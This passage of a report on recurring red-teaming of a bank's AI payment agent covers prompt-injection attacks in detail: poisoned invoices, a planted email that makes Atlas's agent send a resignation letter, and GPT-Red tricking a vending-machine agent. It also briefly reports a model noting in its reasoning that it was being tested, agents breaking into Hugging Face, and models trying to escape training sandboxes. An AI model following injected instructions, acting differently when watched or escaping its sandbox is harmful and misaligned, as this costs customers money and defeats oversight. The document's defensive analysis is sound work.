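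| Rule or practice | What happens again | When | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's DORA | Red-team test of a financial firm's live systems | At least every three years, unless the supervisor changes the interval | Legal duty to red-team |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | No set interval | Legal duty to red-team |
| EU code of practice | Updated report on the model to the EU's AI Office | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions; also when the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Voluntary reporting |
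| California's SB 53 | Public report on the model | With each new or substantially modified frontier model | Legal duty to report |
| OpenAI's practice | Known jailbreaks and variations of them | With each new model | Company policy |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Private benchmarks | With each new release | Outside testing, with no legal duty |

A bank needs to test its AI model at fixed intervals and also after changes such as a new model. If it tests only new models, it won't have to test again when attackers discover a better method against the same one. A three-year interval guarantees another test eventually, but the supplier may replace the model before then.

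Independent results can help a bank decide when to test its agent again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 78 reports on model releases and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It estimates that a single jailbreak attempt has a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which it reported on a day later. Neither figure measures the chance that a poisoned invoice will succeed. But if the new model from a bank's supplier did much worse than the old one, the bank would have a good reason to delay the upgrade and test its agent first.

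The provider of the general-purpose model bears the AI Act's testing duty and SB 53's reporting duties. A bank that just uses the model has to red-team its agent under DORA only if the agent is within the scope of the bank's threat-led penetration test (TLPT). The bank could ask its supplier for advance notice of updates, access to the old version during testing, and prompt warning of any jailbreak that affects agents with payment functions.

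## What do continuous testing and rapid repair add?

A warning about a new jailbreak helps the bank only if someone repairs the weakness. With an annual exercise, an attack that appears in May could keep working until the following April. Large AI developers now search for attacks all year and repair their models and filters as they go, which could cut the delay to days. European supervisors have called for a similar move towards continuous monitoring in banks.

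### From a new attack to a repair

Suppose a researcher tells the bank that a certain invoice makes its agent pay a stranger. The bank could follow the routine that *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes for the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software.

Google collects attacks from its own human red teams, automated attack software, outside researchers and public sources such as blogs. Its staff reproduce each attack, check whether they already know about it, record the harm it does and pass it to the team that can fix the vulnerability. Reproducing an attack on a language model can take many tries. An attack that works one time in ten would fail five times in a row 59% of the time, so engineers who stop after five tries will often dismiss a real attack.

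The quickest repair is a rule in ordinary software. Google can block a piece of text or a combination of function calls by changing a setting, without retraining anything. The bank could likewise stop all payments to the stranger's account on Monday afternoon, but that wouldn't stop the next fraudster. To catch attacks that a narrow rule would miss, Google's engineers also generate variants of each new attack, retrain their filters on some of them, and test the filters on the rest.

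Before the bank releases a new filter, it has to check for regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. Google runs the same simulated attacks with and without each new defence. The bank should also rerun its old attacks and a set of ordinary payments. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that attack success rates vary between sessions, so each comparison needs repeated runs. The review adds that a banking chatbot needs test messages about banking.

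A model can improve in one area while getting worse in another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 resists known prompt injections better than most earlier models, but it is more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user didn't ask for, although this is still rare. Either a successful prompt injection or an unrequested action could cost a customer money.

After the repair, the bank watches live use for related attempts. It should also search its old logs, since a fraudster may have used the invoice before Monday.

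Gavish gives no attack success rates. The article's only figure is a 75% boost in synthetic data generation. This data is used to make repairs, but the boost may or may not make users safer.

### Google's tests of Gemini

Google had published figures for the model itself a year earlier, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the attacks that Google DeepMind has run on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024.

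In the published tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a meeting invitation in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds if Gemini uses a function to send the attacker private data, such as a passport number. The same message has to work across many conversations that the attacker can't see, as it would for a criminal who emails thousands of people. Google also tests attacks that start financial transactions, and says the published results are representative of those too.

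Three search programs developed the messages. In every setting, at least one of them found a message that worked in more than 70% of conversations with Gemini 2.0 when it had no defences. A highly successful message cost less than $10 to develop.

The researchers then tested eight defences, one at a time. They attacked each defence first with messages developed against the undefended model, then with messages adapted by rerunning the searches with the defence in place. The adapted messages did at least as well as the originals in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search. They did worse in the other eight, possibly because the defence gave the search confusing feedback while remaining vulnerable to the original messages. A testing programme therefore needs to keep its old attacks while it adapts new ones.

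For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model on a large set of successful attacks, each paired with the response that Gemini should have given. On 1,799 prompts containing old attacks, the success rate fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18%. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. They ran the searches again on Gemini 2.5, with these results:

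| Search program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google had trained Gemini on attacks that misused the email function and deliberately left out the calendar function. Averaged over the six comparisons, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can pick the search that works best, and for the calendar function, that search still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The training seems to have carried over to the calendar function only partly, and least of all against the best search.

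A second defence, an instruction after the retrieved text not to reveal private information, helped much more. With it, TAP's success rate in the calendar test dropped to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, compared with 10.8% on Gemini 2.0. The bank couldn't simply copy this instruction, because its agent has to pass on account details to make payments. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the instruction works well partly because their tests are simple, with an attacker who needs only one extra function call.

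### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user, including in accounts the user has logged into. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company trained a language model to hijack this agent. The attacking model learns from its successes and failures. Before it settles on an attack, it tests the text in a simulator, which returns everything the agent would have done, including reasoning that outsiders never see.

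In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-team campaign or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the successful attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to every Atlas user. OpenAI can also have the attacker imitate techniques it sees criminals using.

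This example covers the full cycle of testing and repair on a deployed product, but OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer it made users.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave more figures for its stronger attacker, GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training the attacker alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red was rewarded for each valid attack that succeeded, and the defenders were rewarded for resisting and finishing the user's task, so an improvement on one side made the other side's task harder. GPT-Red could alter only a single tool response or some unprotected files, which is roughly what a real outsider might control.

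OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios rebuilt from the Gray Swan contest, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that people beat a search program. Some of GPT-Red's lead may come from extra attempts. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack and did better when it could test drafts on the target.

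GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used the attacks that had worked there against the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A fraudster who practises on a copy of the bank's agent would work in much the same way. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested when it published the results.

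OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the attack arrived through a tool or a document, 3.77% succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The higher figure applies to a poisoned invoice. A static test could easily have missed the problem, since Sol scored 100% in OpenAI's test of known injections through connected apps.

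### Learning from one example

Retraining after a discovery is most useful if it also stops attacks that nobody has found yet. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this effect in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had by then broken even leading defences within hours of release, and the paper suggested that developers concentrate on noticing new jailbreaks and quickly blocking all similar attacks, instead of looking for a defence that never fails.

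"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" tested five defences against six known types of jailbreak on three language models. Each defence received as few as one successful example of each type, and another language model wrote about 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at other harmful requests. The best defence used these imitations, along with harmless messages, to retrain the filter that checks users' input. This cut the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions the filter had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

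When the researchers retrained the filter on the original examples alone, jailbreaks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations.

Whether a 15-fold reduction is enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If a jailbreak worked 60% of the time before the repair, a modified version would work 4% of the time afterwards. An attacker with 50 independent attempts would then have an 87% chance of at least one success. With the 240-fold reduction, the chance would be 12%. The researchers wrote the modified versions in advance and did not adapt them to the retrained filter. They warn that attackers who know how the repair works might design attacks that evade it.

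Developers have since put similar ideas into practice. Google's generated variants serve the same purpose as the imitations, and OpenAI describes its work on Atlas as a "rapid response loop". OpenAI also reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a new kind of direct prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and that the rate is now below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That improvement took several model releases, so it shows that OpenAI can fix a weakness to a class of attacks, but not that it can do so in days.

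### Paying outsiders to report

Developers can't respond to a jailbreak they haven't heard about. A bug bounty offers money for reports of weaknesses within a stated scope. A disclosure channel is a standing address where anyone can report a weakness, with or without a reward.

Bounties attract independent researchers and professional hackers who might otherwise never look at the system. A disclosure channel also lets people who find a weakness by accident, such as a puzzled customer, report it. If reporting is difficult or unrewarding, people may publish what they find instead. Soon after OpenAI released Atlas, Fortune (2025) reported that users were sharing successful prompt injections on social media, where criminals could read them as soon as the company did.

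Google pays for reports through its AI Vulnerability Rewards Program. It also invites researchers to live events where they attack features before release, so it finds some vulnerabilities before customers are exposed to them.

The scope of a bounty affects what people look for. If the bank paid only for universal jailbreaks, nobody would have a financial reason to report an invoice that works on only one type of payment, even though such an invoice is enough for a fraudster.

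Reports can also stop coming in while the system is still vulnerable. Suppose the bank pays £5,000 for any message that makes its agent pay a stranger. If such a message takes 20 hours to find, a researcher earns £250 an hour. Once the bank has fixed the flaws that are easy to find and the next message takes 600 hours, the researcher earns about £8 an hour, and good researchers go elsewhere. A fraudster who expects to steal £60,000 with that message would still make £100 an hour. To keep paying researchers £250 an hour, the bank would have to raise the reward to £150,000.

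Researchers may also stop because bounties usually pay only the first person to report a weakness, which lowers the expected reward. A company that replies slowly or argues about severity will also lose its best contributors.

The bank can't interpret a month without reports unless it knows how many people were still looking, and for how many hours. Even then, the lack of reports is weak evidence that no jailbreak exists, because participants in one of Anthropic's bounties missed a jailbreak that outside experts found.

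### What the loop misses

GPT-5.6's low failure rates measure its resistance to the attacker used in its training. It may do no better than before against other kinds of attack. In OpenAI's adaptive jailbreak tests, Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, so the work on prompt injection brought no clear gain there. OpenAI treats those results as a rough guide because it is still changing the test.

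Google has the same difficulty. Shi and colleagues trained and tested Gemini 2.5 with the same search programs. They say the training may give some protection against other attacks, but that nobody can quantify protection against unknown attacks.

Developers also build their own assumptions into an automated attacker. Under its rules, GPT-Red would never try a fraud that combines a poisoned invoice, a confirming email from the supplier's hacked account and a phone call to the customer. Google's published tests covered mostly text and an attacker who acts once. An AI supplier could reduce these gaps by testing with another organisation's automated attacker, but the two organisations may share assumptions.

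Rapid repair also depends on somebody noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. If a fraudulent payment looks like any other £50 bill, the bank may not recognise it until the customer complains, and some customers never check.

A simple estimate shows how much this matters. Let d be the chance that the bank notices any one successful attack, m the number of successful attacks per day, R the repair time in days and L the payment limit. On average, 1/d attacks succeed before the bank notices one, and another mR succeed during the repair. The expected loss is therefore at most:

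L × (1/d + mR)

Suppose 20 attacks succeed each day and the limit is £50.

| Chance of noticing each attack | Repair in two days | Repair in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £2,500 | £750 |
| 1% | £7,000 | £5,250 |

The faster repair cuts the loss by 70% if the bank notices one attack in ten, but by only 25% if it notices one in a hundred. In the second case, money would probably be better spent on fraud detection.

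Some systems are beyond repair, because criminals can keep an old copy of any model whose weights are public.

Peng and colleagues add that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, because the developer then has time to act. It is a poor defence if a single answer can cause a disaster. For example, it would suit a bank facing £50 thefts better than one where a single payment could empty a company's account.

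### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The bank can make failures smaller by restricting what its agent may do. The expected loss is proportional to the payment limit L, so raising L from £50 to £1,000 makes every figure in the table 20 times as large, an increase that no plausible improvement in repair speed would offset.

The agent also shouldn't have access that a task doesn't require. OpenAI recommends that Atlas users keep the agent logged out of their accounts unless the task needs a login, or log in only to particular sites. The bank's agent doesn't need a customer's account data to explain how to report a lost card. When it does need the data, permission to read transactions but not make payments is usually enough.

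A limit on each payment isn't enough, because one poisoned invoice can go to thousands of customers. If 4,000 customers receive it and the attack works on 5% of them, the fraudster collects 200 payments of £50, or £10,000. If the bank automatically pauses payments to any new recipient after the first £500, he has to open 20 accounts to collect the same amount. He could do that, but it would take time and give the bank more chances to notice.

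Human approval is another barrier. OpenAI designs its agents to ask the user before important actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Atlas also has a "Watch Mode" that, according to Fortune, helps keep users aware and in control when the agent works on sensitive sites.

The bank's payment software should hold every payment to a new recipient until the customer approves it in the bank's app, rather than rely on the model to request approval. OpenAI says it trains GPT-5.6 to follow a written policy on when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI can update that policy quickly, which suits a repair loop, but a successful prompt injection might still stop the model from asking. The app should show the name and account number from the payment order itself, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

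Requiring customers to approve payments works badly if they approve everything. A customer who gets 40 requests a month, nearly all for genuine bills, will soon stop reading them. The bank could ask only about new recipients and unusually large payments, and let the agent pay the regular electricity bill without asking. Even an attentive customer may approve a fraudulent payment if the invoice looks genuine.

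Shi and colleagues recommend combining a better-trained model with defences in the system around it. They mention CaMeL, which treats the model as untrusted and tries to prevent prompt injection with defences outside it. The bank's limits follow the same principle, since they still work when an attacker has completely fooled the agent.

### What scheduled experts still find

People have continued to find weaknesses despite very large automated searches, as AISI's experts did in GPT-5.6. In separate work, AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by retraining its classifiers, and to others by changing the product's engineering or how it enforced its policies. An attacker that only rewrites documents for a model to read would probably have missed some of these vulnerabilities.

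Automated attackers sometimes outperform people. OpenAI's automated attacker found strategies against Atlas that the human campaign had missed, and GPT-Red did far better than people on the rebuilt contest scenarios. AISI's experts use automated techniques themselves. On this evidence, software is now better for searching a scenario that is already defined, while experts are more useful for finding scenarios that nobody thought to define.

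For the bank, many of those scenarios involve people and ordinary software. A red team can phone the helpdesk and ask for a password reset, or search shared folders for an administrator's login. It can also test the repair loop by sending a new kind of poisoned invoice from a test account, without telling the staff who monitor the agent, and recording how long they take to notice it, block it and repair the weakness. An automated attacker that reports straight to the engineers doesn't test whether the staff would notice an attack.

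The earlier exposure model gives a rough estimate of how much it helps to combine automated testing with expert exercises. Suppose again that one new attack appears every six months on average and that repairs are instant, but that the automated attacker can never find one attack in five. With daily automated testing alone, the agent has a 70% chance of being exposed to at least one such attack after three years. A perfect expert exercise once a year, with no testing in between, leaves the agent exposed 57% of the time. Doing both leaves it exposed 18% of the time.

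The one-in-five figure is a guess, and it will change as automated attackers improve. After each exercise, the bank could estimate its own figure by checking how many of the red team's successful attacks its automated tests had already found. It should give the red team its catalogue of known attacks at the start, so that the team doesn't spend part of its four weeks rediscovering them.

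## Which assurance claims can scheduled testing support?

The bank still has to work out what it can claim from the results of its annual exercises and daily automated tests. Engineers in other safety-critical industries set out this reasoning in a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

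The claim is the statement the board wants to rely on, and the evidence includes test results, logs and code reviews. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the bank claims that fraud through its agent will cost customers less than £20,000 a year. It might argue that attackers will rarely succeed, that staff will notice quickly when they do, and that payment limits keep each theft small. Red-team results are evidence about how rarely attackers succeed. If the red team did not warn staff, the results are also evidence about how quickly staff notice. They add little about the payment limits, which engineers can check by reading the code.

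Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt some step of the argument. If the red team never tried a poisoned invoice, that would be a serious defeater here.

Google DeepMind distinguishes safety cases that rest on a model's inability to do harm from those that rest on measures to control it. The bank built its agent to make payments, so it can't argue inability. Its case has to rest on safeguards, so it depends much more on red-teaming than an inability case would.

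### From hours of effort to a level of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold.

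Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to the harm. Each member of a red team then tries to get the requests answered, in any order and any wording, and the developer plots answers obtained against hours spent. The system doesn't ban testers, so the developer adds the time that a banned user would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures. The developer then combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. The result is E(r), the extra time that an attacker would need to get r answers because of the safeguards.

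The next step converts time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a success, p(t) the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend. The expected damage per year is:

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards delay an attacker's progress. Someone who makes Q requests a week to an unprotected assistant has r answers after r/Q weeks. With safeguards, he reaches the same point E(r) later, so:

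p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The assistant's contribution to risk is the difference between the resulting damage and the damage the developer would expect if the assistant didn't exist.

Suppose 20 people a year each spend ten weeks on an attempt. Without the assistant, each has a 2% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, the chance is one percentage point for each week of work, or 10% after ten weeks. If safeguards double the time everything takes, ten weeks of work produces five weeks of progress and a 5% chance. The expected number of successes per year is 0.4 without the assistant, 2 with an unprotected one and 1 with a safeguarded one. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds an expected 0.6 successes a year, which the developer can compare with its threshold.

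After release, the developer updates the risk estimate. The red team keeps searching for jailbreaks, and may look for them on social media or buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then checked it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices still had a lot of other work to do.

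The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so in this example it has to notice the jailbreak within two months. If it relied on one perfect test a year and jailbreaks appeared at random times, it would notice only one in six of them in time. Clymer and colleagues think continuous evaluation, perhaps through a bug bounty, is generally the right approach. A developer that tests only periodically has to extend its curves more cautiously to account for the gaps between tests.

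### Where the case could fail

Much of the argument depends on the red team being better than the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire testers for their record of evading safeguards, pay them for success, replace those who do much worse than the others, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. They would also give the testers at least as much information as attackers have. These are sensible precautions against novices, but the bank's attackers include professional fraudsters. With thousands of attackers, a red team that is better than the average attacker may still be worse than the best one, who can publish their findings.

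Publication also undermines the assumption that attempts are independent. In the example above, the safeguards double everyone's time. If one person posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy, the delay almost disappears for all 20 people at once, and the assistant's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.6 successes a year.

The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts. If the assistant makes the crime look easier and 40 people try instead of 20, the expected number of successes with the safeguarded assistant doubles, even though the safeguards are just as strong.

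The tested system also has to behave like the deployed one. In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues gave two reasons not to worry about a model faking good behaviour during tests. They argued that a misaligned model was unlikely to have goals that involved helping novices cause such harm, and that models didn't seem able to fake reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first reason still seems reasonable for this kind of misuse, but the second has become weaker, since GPT-6 Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test and could control what it wrote there. A developer that made this case in 2025 would now need to revise the second argument.

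Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but say that a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. Too much caution, however, leads to repeated false alarms, which burden the developer's staff and customers needlessly.

The method suits harms that take an attacker many requests and several weeks. It is difficult to apply where a few requests do significant harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The bank's agent faces such a threat, because one poisoned invoice can trigger a payment within seconds. A month's delay would be acceptable only because each theft is small. Twenty successful attacks a day for 30 days would cost £30,000 with a £50 payment limit and £600,000 with a £1,000 limit. The bank's case therefore depends more on the limit than on the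 hours its red team spent.

### Cases that change with the evidence

Clymer and colleagues call a safety case an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise argues that safety cases for the most advanced AI need to consider a system's capabilities throughout its life. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, proposes certifying a deployment's rules only if the measured failure rates stay within stated limits. Any change to the model, the prompt, the agents' resources or the rules would require a new certificate. Other deployers can reuse the paper's procedure, but they have to measure their own failure rates.

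Under this strict standard, the bank would rarely have a valid certificate unless most of the retesting ran automatically, because it edits its agent's prompt often. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles to a safety case that updates itself. Live systems produce too much data for people to review, revising the argument automatically is difficult when the AI's behaviour changes, and there are no common standards for managing the evidence.

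Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues praise the company for making its argument unusually explicit, but judge that the tests support much less than the case claims. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. A bank makes the same leap if it sees an agent refuse a set of test invoices and concludes that the agent can't make a fraudulent payment.

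The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to Google DeepMind's argument that an AI under ordinary oversight would need great stealth to do severe damage. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, without any stealth. If the theory of how harm happens is wrong, even accurate tests may measure the wrong thing.

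Barrett and colleagues also doubt how long the safety case stays valid. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will too. They object that the developer is trying to improve some of the underlying abilities in the meantime, because those abilities make products more useful. They want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

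OpenAI has moved in this direction since its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, under the guidelines another employee writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a problem, such as a new vulnerability, that could invalidate the case.

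By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from the isolated systems where it trains new models. The safety cases mostly concern training, so a bank can't use them as evidence about its payment agent, but the bank could copy the dissent report and the plan to pause.

Customers of released models can check the reports that OpenAI publishes under EU rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk.

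Outside review is hard to fit into these schedules. The review of Google DeepMind's case took three months, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra appeared within 75 days of GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers could save time by checking only the branches of a case that a new version affects, provided the developer identifies them truthfully.

### Claims that a scheduled test can support

An annual red-teaming exercise can support the following five claims in a safety case, if the bank keeps the right evidence.

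| Claim | Evidence to keep | How long the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| This weakness existed | Attack, version, logs and number of tries | Permanently, as a fact about that version |
| This repair stops this attack | Repeated replays on the repaired version | Until someone changes a relevant part |
| The defenders detected this scenario | Timed logs from both sides; proof that staff had no warning | Permanently, as a fact about that occasion |
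| This version resisted this team for this effort | Hours, skills, tools, access, and what the team tried | Permanently, as a fact about that exercise |
| This version did better than the last | The same test on both, with enough runs | Until either the version or the attackers' methods change |

The easiest claim to support is that a weakness exists, since one genuine success proves it. The bank should still record how often the attack works. If it succeeds in 5 of 50 replays, the best estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 22%. The report should also list any advantages the testers were given.

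The same success rate determines how many replays the bank needs to test a repair. An attack that works 10% of the time would fail 29 times in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. So 29 replays without a success are reasonable evidence that the repair had some effect, and 300 would put the 95% upper limit on that exact attack's success rate at 1%. The 3/n rule is more reliable here than for a whole red-team exercise, because replays of one message in fresh conversations with an unchanged model are close to independent. In ordinary software that always gives the same result, one replay may be enough to test a repair.

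The bank can claim that a repair stops a particular attack, but it shouldn't claim on that basis to have fixed prompt injection. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that companies turn selected successful attacks into permanent regression tests and include records of the red-teaming exercises and repairs in their safety arguments.

Detection results are harder to generalise. If the bank's staff notice three of four attacks, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 19% to 99%. The four attacks probably also differed in difficulty. A useful report would leave out percentages and record that staff noticed the poisoned invoice after two days and never noticed the password theft.

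A claim that the agent resisted a team is true even if the team was bad, so the description of the team matters. The board should know whether the testers had attacked an AI agent before, whether they were paid more for succeeding, and how many different ideas they tried.

Comparing two versions avoids some of these problems, because even a mediocre team can reveal a large difference between them, but small tests mislead easily. Suppose an attack tool succeeds in 12 of 100 scenarios against the old version and 5 of 100 against the new one. If the versions were equally strong, a difference at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time. If the tool instead succeeded in 48 of 400 scenarios and 20 of 400, the success rates would be the same, but a difference that large would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

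Human testers who spend two weeks attacking the old version will be more skilled when they start on the new one, which makes the new version look worse than it is. To offset this, the bank can use two teams that test the versions in opposite orders. It also needs attacks that the supplier didn't use to train the new version.

### Claims that scheduled testing can't support alone

The claim "no successful attack exists" covers every message anyone could send. A clean test covers only a tiny sample of them, and the 3/n limit can never rule out a successful attack. For simple controls, engineers may be able to give stronger evidence by showing from the code that, for example, no order above £50 reaches the payment system, whatever the language model writes. Nobody can currently show in this way that a model will recognise every malicious invoice.

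The claim that "the agent will resist attack until the next test" requires evidence about the months between tests. Even if March's result was perfect, the bank would still need to know how often new attacks appear, how fast it notices them and how fast it repairs the agent. Continuous testing, a bounty and good fraud monitoring can provide some of that evidence. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly says that the argument for safeguards that restrain the model itself is strongest when developers regularly validate them with adversarial tests, and becomes much harder to maintain once models are better than people at software engineering and cyber security.

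The bank also cannot claim that attackers with more time or better tools will fail. Testing for 640 hours without success is not evidence of what happens in the 2,000th hour, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks show how badly defences can do against a stronger attacker than their designers tested. If an attack succeeds in testing, a stronger attacker with the same access could succeed too. If it fails, a weaker attacker would probably also fail, but only if they are weaker in every relevant way, since an unskilled employee who can read the filter's rules may succeed where a skilled outsider failed.

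Untested functions are another gap. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and add monitoring of whole action sequences. An agent with 12 functions has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, so a team that tests each function separately leaves all of these combinations untested.

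Finally, a red team that finds nothing doesn't rule out an earlier break-in. Red teams look for ways in, not for traces of past break-ins such as strange payments, unfamiliar logins or missing logs. If a thief used a flaw in January and an update removed it in February, a red team testing in March would not find it. To check for earlier break-ins, the bank has to search its records and compare payments with what customers asked for. If it keeps logs for only 90 days, it can say very little about anything before that.

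Red-team findings can help a bank investigate whether an attack has already been used against it. When testers find a type of invoice that fools the bank's AI agent, staff can search old invoices for it. If they find none, the bank has some evidence that nobody used that attack during the period its records cover.

### Improvement and performance

Recurring red-teaming can't support the claims listed above, but MITRE argues that it is still worthwhile. AI systems need repeated updates and patches, and people will keep discovering vulnerabilities in old systems as well as new ones, so an organisation that stops looking will fall behind. MITRE wants independent teams to test high-risk systems before the US government buys them and while it uses them. It also asks for a record of each system's components, data and testing, and for public reports where appropriate.

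This argument holds even when a test finds flaws. If a bank's red team finds a way to steal money and the bank closes it, customers are better off, however often other attacks still succeed. Regular exercises also produce a history of comparable tests and teach staff what an attack looks like. MITRE treats assurance as a process that lasts for a system's whole life, with each round of testing and repair adding to the confidence that people can reasonably have.

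Majumdar and colleagues accept that red-teaming is useful but think organisations expect too much of it. They say an organisation has to track what the team finds, rank the problems by risk, fix them and check that the fixes don't cause new ones. Without this follow-up, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They also want it to be part of a wider programme of testing and monitoring, since no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem.

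The two positions are compatible, but Majumdar and colleagues identify the condition on which MITRE's argument depends. MITRE hopes that published reports will increase trust. Trust should rise only if the reports include what the organisation did about the findings. Suppose one bank finds three weaknesses, repairs all three and has the testers try again, while another finds twelve and repairs two. The second bank's report looks more thorough, and if both banks state publicly that they red-team their agents every year, the public will probably trust them equally.

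Majumdar and colleagues say organisations needn't address every risk that testers identify, and a bank may reasonably accept a flaw that could cost a customer £2. It should record who accepted the risk and why.

A test is only for show if no result would change what the bank's board does, so the board can ask before the test begins which results would change a decision. It might agree in advance to switch off payments to new recipients if the team steals more than £500, and to delay the next release if staff take longer than a day to notice. The imaginary developer in Clymer and colleagues' case also sets its threshold before it sees the results.

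### A statement that the bank could defend

The security chief wanted to tell the board that, until the end of September, version 4.2 of the agent would withstand 600 hours of attack by a fraudster. The red team's 640 hours of testing without a successful attack don't support that claim. By the earlier 58-to-1 ratio, they support a 5% limit on the chance of success only for an attack of about 11 hours. Starting from a neutral prior instead raises this to about 34 hours. Both figures assume a constant success rate.

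Suppose the testers also found that the agent could reveal another customer's balance, and that staff took nine days to notice the attack. The bank repaired the balance fault in version 4.3 and invited the testers back. The security chief could then write:

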